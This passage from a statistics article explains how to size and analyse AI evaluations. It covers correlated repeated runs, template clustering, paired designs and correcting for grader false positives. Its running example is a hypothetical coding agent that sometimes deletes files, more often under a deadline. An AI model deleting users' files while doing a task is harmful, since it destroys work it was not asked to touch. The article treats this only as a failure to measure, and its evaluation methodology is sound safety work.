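In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. In the main analysis, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. For the typical model, then, repeated runs of one problem could count as at most about 1.3 independent trials, and unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

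Treating the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. For the 99 problems themselves, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation treated stable differences in difficulty between problems as random noise. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

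Agents also tend to repeat their successes and failures. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their systems 64 times per question. They found ρ between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests research across several documents. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest questions, where its accuracy was only 6.6%. At that ρ, a question it had answered correctly once still had about a 35% chance of a correct answer on the next run.

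Their paper also recommends a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if they were independent. With 64 runs per question and ρ = 0.5, the true standard error for new questions is nearly six times as large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, corrects for this dependence. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found ρ = 0.258, so its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

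We can't assume that these values apply to rare failures. Most come from models' success rates on tasks that vary widely in difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, which tends to raise ρ. A developer can measure the correlation for the failure they care about by rerunning prompts that have failed.

Repeated runs can still reveal failures that a single run would miss. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that a model that occasionally complies with a harmful request looks the same in a single-run test as one that always refuses. Broadwater ran about 90 safety prompts repeatedly and modeled the responses as independent, but warned that the resulting uncertainty may be too small because of shared model state and problems with the service. Differences between the prompts are probably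 a bigger concern when the results are meant to apply to new prompts.

### How many times to run each prompt

For a fixed number of trials, the estimate is most precise when each trial uses a different prompt. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, so running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

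New prompts often cost more than new runs, though. A test case for a coding agent may need a realistic repository, a task and a way to check for damage. Let c be the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of a run. K prompts with m runs each then cost K(c + m), measured in runs. Multiplying this by the variance, and dropping the constant p(1 − p), gives

(c + m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = cρ + (1 − ρ) + mρ + c(1 − ρ)/m

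Only the last two terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per prompt is

m = √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ]

*The Implementation Lottery* (2026), which applies the formula to audits of automated research, attributes it to Cochran's work on two-stage sampling from 1977.

Suppose a new test case for the coding agent costs $20 and a run costs $0.50, so c is 40. With ρ = 0.099, the best number of runs is √(40 × 9.09) ≈ 19. A budget of $10,000 would then buy:

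| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Trials | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | 487 | 487 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 2,110 |
| 19 | 338 | 6,422 | 2,310 |
| 50 | 222 | 11,100 | 1,900 |

Anything from 10 to 30 runs gives an effective sample size within 9% of the best. A larger ρ makes repetition less worthwhile, and at ρ = 0.74 the best number of runs falls to about four.

In the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, repeating runs on the same problem improved precision only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. They still recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot, because one run per problem isn't enough to estimate ρ.

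The formula minimizes the variance of an estimate. But if the developer expects to see no failures and plans to report the bound based on prompts, the number of prompts matters most. The same $10,000 would give a bound of 0.6% with 487 prompts and 0.9% with 338.

### Templates, prompts and runs

Prompts can also be related to one another. A developer might write 20 templates and make 10 prompts from each by changing the file names and programming languages. There are then two correlations: ρ₁ between runs of the same prompt, and ρ₂ between runs of different prompts from the same template. With v prompts per template and m runs per prompt, each trial shares a prompt with m − 1 others and only a template with m(v − 1) others. The design effect is

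1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + m(v − 1)ρ₂

Even a small ρ₂ can have a large effect because it applies to so many pairs of trials. With 50 runs of each prompt, ρ₁ = 0.099 and ρ₂ = 0.05, the design effect is 28, so the 10,000 trials give about as much information as 350 independent ones. If vulnerability depended entirely on the template, so that 1% of templates failed 10% of the time regardless of the file names, the chance of seeing no failures in the 10,000 trials would be 0.99^20 ≈ 82%. The rule of three would then apply to the 20 templates.

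Miller measured the effect of related questions on three benchmarks by calculating clustered standard errors, which don't require an estimate of ρ. The method adds up the scores' deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squares these totals and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of questions. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up instead of canceling.

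The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. MGSM has ten versions of each question, so its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as answers to separate questions, and recommends averaging them first.

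*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether a developer can predict the loss of precision before running an evaluation. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, a ten-point gap between two models could easily be noise. The intraclass correlation within templates was 0.74.

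Pilot data from 15 other source questions predicted this loss well, but only after a correction. The ordinary design effect implies that the standard deviation should grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8, but on problems outside the pilot it grew by a factor of 3.5. The set of 100 templates included much of the available pool, so its scores varied less than they would have if the templates had come from an unlimited pool. Multiplying the variance between templates by 1 − t/T, where t is the number drawn and T the number available, accounts for this. With this correction, the predicted factor was 3.49 and the measured factor was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and individual predictions were off by −13% to +16%.

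The correction makes sense when the available templates are the whole population of interest. If the population of interest is instead a coding agent's future prompts, the ordinary design effect is the right one.

Some shared sources matter much less. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same repository. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Results from 10 earlier systems predicted the typical loss for 119 others to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories, and results from three earlier systems were nearly as accurate.

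Such predictions take little extra computation if earlier results exist. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only if the developer reused its estimate of ρ. Qiu also cautions that ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. It also depends on the outcome being measured. For example, a repository may have little effect on whether an agent solves a task but have an unusual folder layout that causes most of the agent's deletions.

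When an evaluation has several levels, the best use of the budget depends on which level varies most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Its method therefore added new questions first, then new wordings of the prompt once the questions ran out, which roughly halved the error. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), which makes programs from templates and tests each program in several states, compares every combination of templates, programs and tests that the budget allows. High variance within programs favors more tests of each program, while high variance between templates favors new templates.

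### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller for a common minimum of about 50 clusters. The paper adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal 5% significance level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, has the same weakness. In Qiu's GSM-Symbolic test, its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench, they contained it 53% of the time with tasks from two repositories and never with tasks from one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

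One partial fix is to reduce the effective sample size further. Anglin multiplies it by (1.96/t)², where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom for K clusters. This cuts the effective sample size by about 25% with 10 clusters and by half with five. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, the adjustment raised the coverage of one common interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

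Another fix is to take ρ from outside the test. Qiu used ρ from pilot data and widened ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on both benchmarks, even with tasks from one repository. But coverage fell as low as 76% for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Safety tests that count a prompt as failed if any of several runs fails use the same kind of score, so they may need more caution.

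NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the differences between questions as part of the analysis. It tested them on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that they measured uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages. But mixed models also need variation in the results, and a test with almost no failures has very little.

When failures are rare, a confidence interval can be unreliable even with many prompts if only a few of them ever fail. The coding agent's test has 200 prompts, well above the usual minimum of 50 clusters, but on average only two are vulnerable. The ordinary 95% interval with a clustered standard error contains the true deletion rate only about 80% of the time, mostly because the test often includes no vulnerable prompts or just one.

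A developer in this position can count the prompts that failed at least once and use an exact interval. If two of the 200 prompts produced deletions, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. The interval is for the share of prompts that would produce at least one deletion in 50 runs, which can be much higher than the share of trials that end in a deletion.

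## Testing both conditions on the same prompts

If the developer's test set contains three times as many vulnerable prompts as it should, the estimated deletion rate will be about three times too high. But if the developer uses a paired design, running the same prompts with and without the deadline, both rates will be too high by about the same factor, and their ratio will still be about right. Correlation between runs of the same prompt makes a single rate less precise, but it makes a paired comparison more precise because differences between prompts cancel.

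Miller gives the general result for two models that answer the same n questions. Sharing the questions reduces the variance of the difference between their average scores by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on a question. Miller calls this reduction "free", since it needs no extra trials. (In Miller's worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, the formula halves the variance. The paper says it falls by a third, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

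### McNemar's test

If the developer runs each prompt once with the deadline and once without, a prompt that fails both times or neither time gives no evidence about which condition is worse. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one of the two runs fails. Let b be the number of prompts that fail only without the deadline and c the number that fail only with it. If the deadline has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, and the exact two-sided p-value is

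p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, s)] / 2^(b + c)

where s is the smaller of b and c, and any result above 1 counts as 1. This is the same coin-toss calculation as the exact test for separate arms, without the prompts that failed twice. Six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, are again the minimum for significance.

The exact test is conservative here too. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(b + c, b)/2^(b + c), from the two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although this isn't guaranteed in other scenarios. With the mid-p version, five discordant pairs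 in the same direction are enough for significance at the 5% level.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's exact test in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* to check whether safety training had made a small model worse at mathematics. The original model solved 186 of 200 problems, and a version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, solved 176. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.088. The original alone solved 16 problems and the trained version alone solved 6, so the exact test, which uses only these 22 problems, gives 0.052. The mid-p version would give 0.035.

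Many reports give only the two overall rates, which aren't enough to calculate the number of discordant pairs. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, show that readers can often recover this number from the p-value. In their example, 60 patients with severe sepsis and a fungal infection were matched with 60 who had sepsis alone. In the first group 42 patients died, compared with 30 in the second, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.023 (z = 2.27). Since z = (c − b)/√(b + c) and c − b = 42 − 30 = 12, there were (12/2.27)² ≈ 28 discordant pairs, split 20 to 8.

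### One run per prompt and condition

McNemar's test doesn't estimate the ratio itself. For n pairs, the variance of the log ratio is approximately

(1/n)[1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 2p₁₁/(p₁p₂)]

where p₁₁ is the probability that both runs of a prompt fail. The formula comes from the delta method, which *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) applies to the ratio between the probabilities of an extreme event with and without human influence on the climate. The derivation is the same as for separate arms, except for a term for the covariance between the two estimated rates:

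Var[ln(p̂₂/p̂₁)] ≈ Var(p̂₁)/p₁² + Var(p̂₂)/p₂² − 2Cov(p̂₁, p̂₂)/(p₁p₂)

When both conditions are tested on the same n prompts, the covariance between the two estimated failure rates is (p₁₁ − p₁p₂)/n, where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates and p₁₁ is the probability that both conditions fail on the same prompt. If the two runs of a prompt are independent, p₁₁ equals p₁p₂, so the covariance is zero and the variance formula is the same as for separate arms.

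Suppose, as before, that 1% of prompts are vulnerable and that the coding agent deletes a file on 10% of runs of these prompts. Suppose also that the deadline raises that rate to 20%. Then p₁₁ is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, and the bracket is 1,000 + 500 − 200 = 1,300, compared with 1,498 for separate arms. Detecting the doubling takes about 21,200 prompts instead of 24,500 per arm, only 13% fewer.

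Testing both conditions on the same prompts gains little because even a vulnerable prompt usually doesn't fail on a single run. Of the 21,200 prompts, about 38 would fail only with the deadline, 17 only without it and 4 in both conditions. If failures were perfectly repeatable, every prompt that failed without the deadline would also fail with it, and about 8,200 prompts would be enough.

The correlation between the two results for a prompt also has a ceiling when the rates differ. By a formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), it can't exceed 0.71 if the rates are 1 and 2 per 1,000. In the coding example it is only 0.14. Pairing helps more when both outcomes are common. Across 40 comparisons of models on public benchmarks, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

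### Repeated runs on shared prompts

Repeated runs make pairing much more useful, because a vulnerable prompt is then likely to fail in both conditions. Suppose the developer runs each of J prompts 50 times with the deadline and 50 times without it. The table lists the contributions to the variance of the log ratio, each divided by J.

| Source of variance | Separate prompts for each arm | Shared prompts |
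|---|---|---|
| Chance in drawing the prompts | 99 + 99 | 0 |
| Chance in the runs without the deadline | 18 | 18 |
| Chance in the runs with the deadline | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 224 | 26 |

An unlucky draw of prompts in either arm distorts the ratio unless the arms share prompts, in which case the draw changes both rates by the same proportion and cancels completely. Using the constants from the unpaired sample size formula, the developer needs 7.85 × 224/0.480 ≈ 3,660 prompts per arm if the prompts are separate, but about 425 if they are shared. Sharing prompts therefore reduces the trials per arm from 183,000 to about 21,250.

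This is also the number of trials needed with one run per prompt and condition. If the deadline multiplies every prompt's failure rate by the same factor, the variance depends only on the total number of trials, so 50 more runs of old prompts are as useful as single runs of 50 new ones. This isn't true when estimating a single rate.

The analysis has to preserve the pairing to get this benefit. Latif and colleagues compared a model with three retrained versions on 200 harmful requests, with eight responses per request from each. They computed intervals by resampling whole requests, keeping all the models' responses to each request together. Eight responses were needed because two earlier evaluations with one response per request had contradicted each other. Although their recorded settings were the same, the GRPO version's unsafe rate was 3.0 percentage points above the original's in one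 and 5.5 points below it in the other. With eight responses per request, the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.6. The single-response comparisons were unstable even though failures were fairly common, at about 15% for the original model.

### Too few vulnerable prompts

The figure of 425 prompts comes from a normal approximation, which is poor here because only about four of those prompts would ever fail. About 7% of test sets that size would contain at most one vulnerable prompt. The problem gets worse with more runs, because the formula then gives fewer prompts. For 500 runs per condition, it gives 43 prompts, but 65% of sets that size contain no vulnerable prompts, so no number of runs could reveal the effect.

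According to *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016), the delta method performs badly when the estimated log ratio has a skewed distribution. This is a particular concern for large ratios, because the estimated baseline rate can't go below zero. The developer should therefore calculate power by simulation, drawing a new set of prompts each time.

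The choice of test makes a large difference. The Mantel–Haenszel test compares failure counts within each prompt, then combines the differences across prompts. Fagerland and colleagues point out that with one run per prompt and condition, its statistic is the square of McNemar's. With 425 prompts and 50 runs per condition, the Mantel–Haenszel test has about 75% power, slightly below the planned 80%.

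A more conservative option is the sign test, which counts only whether each prompt failed more often with the deadline or without it. The test can't reach significance unless at least six prompts show a difference, and a set of 425 prompts has only about a 25% chance of containing six or more vulnerable ones. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,100 prompts.

The Mantel–Haenszel test has more power because it treats each run as separate evidence. A large increase on a single prompt can make it significant, which shows that the deadline matters for that prompt but is weak evidence about others. The sign test is significant only when the pattern is consistent across prompts, so a significant result is better evidence about prompts the developer hasn't tried.

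### When the effect differs between prompts

Pairing removes differences in how vulnerable the prompts are, but not differences in how they respond to the deadline. Let pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂ be the failure rates of prompt i without and with the deadline. With J shared prompts and m runs in each condition, the variance of the log ratio is approximately

(1/J){E[(pᵢ₂/p₂ − pᵢ₁/p₁)²] + W/m}

where W measures the chance variation in single runs and is 1,300 in the example above. The first term is zero if the deadline multiplies every prompt's rate by the same factor. If the factor varies, this term is positive, and only more prompts can reduce its contribution.

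For example, the deadline might double the overall rate by making another 1% of prompts vulnerable, with a 10% deletion rate, while leaving the original 1% unchanged. The first term is then 50 and W is 1,350. The table compares this case with two others in which the overall rate also doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000. Its numbers come from the normal approximation.

| Effect of the deadline | Separate prompts per arm, 50 runs | Shared prompts, 50 runs | Shared prompts, 500 runs |
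|---|---|---|---|
| The same vulnerable prompts fail twice as often | 3,660 | 425 | 43 |
| Twice as many prompts are vulnerable | 2,860 | 1,260 | 860 |
| All prompts are equally vulnerable and fail twice as often | 490 | 490 | 49 |

If the deadline makes new prompts vulnerable, the developer needs at least about 820 shared prompts, no matter how many runs it does. If failures are spread evenly over all prompts, pairing doesn't improve precision, because there are no differences between prompts to cancel. Pairing still halves the number of prompts the developer has to write.

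Medical researchers face the same problem in trials where each hospital unit uses both treatments in turn. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, multiply the sample size for independent patients by

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

Here m is the number of patients per unit in each period, ρ is the correlation between patients in the same unit and period, and η is the correlation between patients in the same unit but different periods. If η is zero, the factor is the ordinary design effect, and using both treatments in each unit gives no advantage. If η equals ρ, the factor is 1 − ρ, and clustering does not reduce precision.

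A small error in η can leave a trial with far too few units. Arnup and colleagues give the example of a trial designed to detect a 10% reduction in length of stay in intensive care, with 200 patients per unit in each period. With ρ = 0.038 and η = 0.032, the trial needed 27 units, compared with 196 if each unit used only one treatment. If η was 0.010 instead, it needed 77 units, but Australia and New Zealand had only 37 of the relevant kind.

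In the hospital trials, η is lower than ρ because units change over time. In an AI test, η is the correlation between a run with the condition and a run without it on the same prompt, and it is lower than ρ when the condition's effect varies between prompts. Arnup and colleagues cite suggestions to assume that η is 80% or 50% of ρ when nobody has measured it. For the coding agent, with ρ = 0.099 and 50 runs per condition, the factor is 0.90 if η equals ρ and 1.89 if η is 80% of ρ, which roughly doubles the number of prompts needed.

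When prompts are made from templates, running the same prompts in both conditions removes differences in vulnerability between templates as well as between prompts. Similarly, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that a crossover trial is most efficient when the same people, and not just the same clusters, receive both treatments, because differences between people and between clusters then cancel out.

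Once repeated runs have removed most of the chance variation, the remaining budget should go to new prompts. Zhou and colleagues compared a detailed prompt with a minimal one on the same programming problems. Even with this paired design and five runs each, they could not reliably detect a prompt effect smaller than about 5 percentage points.

### Comparing models and comparing prompts

In *Who Gets Named*, the July 2026 study of when language models name individuals, the same clustering hurt some comparisons and helped others. Its 120 prompts asked for a person to hire or buy from, such as the best real estate agent in Warsaw. Four models with web search answered each prompt five times. Naming somebody is neither a failure nor rare (it happened in 26% of answers), but the statistical structure is the same.

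Correlation within prompts (ρ = 0.258) gave a design effect of about 5.9, which reduced the precision of comparisons between groups of prompts, such as those about real estate and those about insurance.

Comparisons between models were more precise because all four models answered every prompt. Applying the design effect would have corrected those comparisons in the wrong direction. The study instead shuffled the results among the models within each prompt 20,000 times to see how large the differences would be by chance. The observed differences were far larger (p < 0.0001). Grok 4.5 named a person in 38.0% of answers, Perplexity Sonar Pro in 34.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 21.8% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%.

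Even with pairing, the gap between the top two models, Grok and Perplexity, was not statistically significant. It was 1.44 standard errors when all answers were treated as independent and 1.80 in a test stratified by prompt. The shuffling test shows only that the models differed on these 120 prompts. An estimate of the average gap on new prompts also has to allow for variation in the gap from prompt to prompt.

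The study compared languages on too few prompts. Nine English prompts had exact translations into a local language for the same city and profession. The models named a person in 66 of 180 answers to the English versions and 28 of 180 answers to the translations. Treating the answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007. Correcting for clustering raises it to 0.074, and a test on the nine paired differences gives 0.095. If the true gap is as large as the observed one, 80% power would require roughly 25 pairs. Collecting more answers to the same nine pairs would not remove the variation between pairs in the effect of language.

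## Errors in grading rare failures

Few developers can read 24,500 transcripts per arm, so a language model usually grades them. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of failures it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of good trials it flags. When failures are rare, false positives distort the estimated failure rate far more than missed failures do, because almost every trial is a good one that the grader could wrongly flag.

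### How false positives swamp real failures

Suppose the grader catches 90% of the coding agent's deletions and wrongly flags 1% of good trials. In 100,000 trials at the agent's true rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 deletions and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good trials. The reported failure rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true one, and 92% of the flags are false. In general,

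flag rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Even if the agent never deleted anything, the grader's false positives would produce an average measured failure rate of 1%. Such an agent would have only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a flag, so the rule of three is of little use here unless humans check the grader's results.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts to estimate how often users see forbidden content. If the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. Missed failures can lower the estimate only by the share missed, but false positives can multiply it. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable,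 and treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until reviewers have checked it.

MagicSchool, a schools software company, had an even worse ratio of false flags to real ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the company's 21 graders raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases, and only 24 of those flags were real failures. The team chose one of three language models for each grader, made most of the grading instructions more lenient (10 of the 21 graders now pass anything ambiguous), and required many of the graders to reach the same verdict several times before raising a flag. That left 88 flags, 43 of them real. False flags fell from about 7.6% to 0.09% of all judgments, which is low enough to study a failure rate of 1% but still close to the coding agent's entire failure rate.

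### How grading errors shrink a ratio

With the deadline, the coding agent's true failure rate is 2 per 1,000 and its flag rate is 1.178%. Without the deadline, these rates are 1 per 1,000 and 1.089%. The true ratio is 2, but the ratio of flag rates is 1.08, because false positives add nearly the same amount to both arms. The sample size formula for ratios gives about 222,000 trials per arm with the flag rates, compared with 24,500 with the true rates.

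| False-positive rate (sensitivity 90%) | Share of flags that are false, no deadline | Apparent ratio for a true doubling | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 1.08 | 222,000 |
| 0.1% | 53% | 1.47 | 46,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1.90 | 29,000 |
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 27,200 |

Misses alone don't change the ratio if the grader misses the same share of failures in both arms. If a grader had no false positives but caught only half of the deletions in each arm, the measured rates would still differ by a factor of two, though detecting that difference would take about 49,000 trials per arm.

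False flags may make a published ratio understate the real one. OpenAI's monitor raised 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, a ratio of 2.1. If 17 of each model's flags had been false, the real ratio would have been 56 to 17, or 3.3.

### Correcting for known error rates

A tester who knows s and f can solve the flag-rate equation for p:

p = (flag rate − f)/(s − f)

For the coding agent, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails when s equals f, because the grader then flags good and failed trials equally often, so its flags carry no information.

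The correction removes the bias but not the noise from the false positives. Even if the developer knew both error rates exactly, estimating the deletion rate to within ±20% would take about 1.3 million trials, compared with 96,000 for a perfect grader.

In practice, the developer has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, a group of trials that both a person and the grader have judged. If q is the flag rate in n machine-graded trials, and the calibration set contains m₀ good trials and m₁ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

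[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)²

More machine grading reduces only the first term, but the second is the problem when failures are rare. With 1,000 good trials in the calibration set, the second term alone gives a standard error of 3.5 per 1,000, which is 3.5 times the rate the developer wants to measure. If the estimate of f were 1.2% instead of 1%, the corrected deletion rate would be −0.13%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the formula often gives negative rates, and that treating the error rates as certain when using it understates the uncertainty.

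Reaching a precision of ±20% would take about 1.2 million human-checked good trials. People could reach the same precision by grading 96,000 trials without using the machine.

Correcting for grading errors works better when outcomes are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On a calibration set, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study resampled both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times, so its intervals account for uncertainty in both. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.7% to 9%, a range too wide to correct an estimate of a 0.1% failure rate.

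*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the correction to language-model graders and adds a method for dividing the calibration labels between true failures and good trials. The coding agent's developer should check more than 300 good trials for every failure, according to the variance formula.

A developer who only needs to show that a rate is below some threshold can adjust the threshold instead of correcting the estimate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. To show that the agent fails in fewer than 1 of 100 trials, the developer has to show a flag rate below 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.01 = 1.89%. The expected flag rate of 1.09% is 0.80 percentage points below that limit. For a threshold of 1 in 500, the limit is 1.18%, only 0.09 points above the expected rate, so a small error in f would decide the result.

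### Checking every flagged trial

People use their time much more efficiently when they check only the trials that the grader flags. Suppose the developer runs 27,200 trials in each arm. The grader flags about 620 of the 54,400 trials, and people confirm about 24 deletions without the deadline and 49 with it, which is enough to detect the doubling with the usual power. Reading those 620 transcripts lets the developer run nearly 400,000 fewer trials.

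This two-stage design removes false positives but can't recover the failures the grader missed. If the grader's sensitivity is the same in both arms, these misses cancel in the ratio. They still make the estimate of each arm's failure rate too low, and they are hard to check for.

Suppose people audit 1,000 unflagged trials and find no missed deletions. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of unflagged trials could still contain one, which is three times the total failure rate the developer is trying to measure. If the confirmed rate is 0.09%, the true rate could be as high as 0.39%, and the grader might be catching only 23% of deletions. If the grader actually catches 90% of deletions, only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged trials contains a missed one, so an audit of 1,000 will usually find nothing.

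Planting failures is an easier way to check a grader's sensitivity. MagicSchool's team had language models generate obvious failures and kept 570 that people had reviewed, with 12 to 79 for each grader. The revised graders caught all of them. Even so, Rohlfs and colleagues note that the lower confidence limit on sensitivity is only 73.5% for the grader with 12 cases and 95.4% for the one with 79. Real failures may also be subtler than planted ones.

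*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. An unchecked grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. According to the paper, such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human data. If the developer knew that the grader's sensitivity was 20% for each trial, n trials without a flag would give an upper bound of about 15/n instead of 3/n. But the developer can't measure the sensitivity without finding failures in some other way.

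### Auditing the most suspicious unflagged trials

Many graders give a score instead of a yes or no, and missed failures probably tend to score higher than other unflagged trials. Auditors can therefore sample high-scoring trials more often, then weight each result by one divided by the trial's chance of selection.

Suppose 100,000 trials contain 10 missed deletions, and nine of these are in the top-scoring 5% of unflagged trials. An auditor who has time for 1,000 checks could divide them in several ways:

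| Checks in the top 5% | Checks in the rest | Expected misses found | Variance of the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.1 | 989 |
| 400 | 600 | 0.7 | 268 |
| 900 | 100 | 1.6 | 989 |

The first row is close to what a simple random sample would give. The second reduces the variance by a factor of 3.7. The third finds the most misses but has no advantage in precision, because one miss among the thinly sampled trials would count as 940 misses.

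Sampling by score doesn't improve the guaranteed upper bound after a clean audit. All the misses might have low scores, and 600 clean checks of low-scoring items give a bound of about 0.5%, which is worse than the 0.3% from a simple random sample. To claim a smaller upper bound, the auditor has to trust the scores.

Pinterest sets each post's sampling weight by multiplying its views by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives every post some chance of selection, so sampling can still find violations that the risk model misses. Dobi and colleagues advise using the weakest preference for high-risk posts that still finds enough violations. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) chooses the sampling rule with the smallest worst-case variance when the scores may be wrong by a limited amount. Adaptive methods can still fail on rare events. *Pro-Active Inference*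 (2026) found that its intervals missed the true value far too often on a rare-event dataset.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many machine labels with a small random sample of human ones. It takes the flag rate across all the machine-graded trials and adds a correction from the trials that people also graded:

estimate = flag rate in the large set + (human failure rate − flag rate) in the small set

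The estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the grader makes, as long as the human sample is random and the human labels are correct. The developer doesn't need to know s or f. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies both flag rates by a weight chosen to minimize the variance, so a poor grader can have little effect on the estimate.

PPI isn't always better than using human labels alone. The next table shows how many human labels each method needs for a given precision, relative to using only human labels. The figures assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a sensitivity of 90% and unlimited machine grading, and are derived from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

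| False-positive rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6 | 10.0 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

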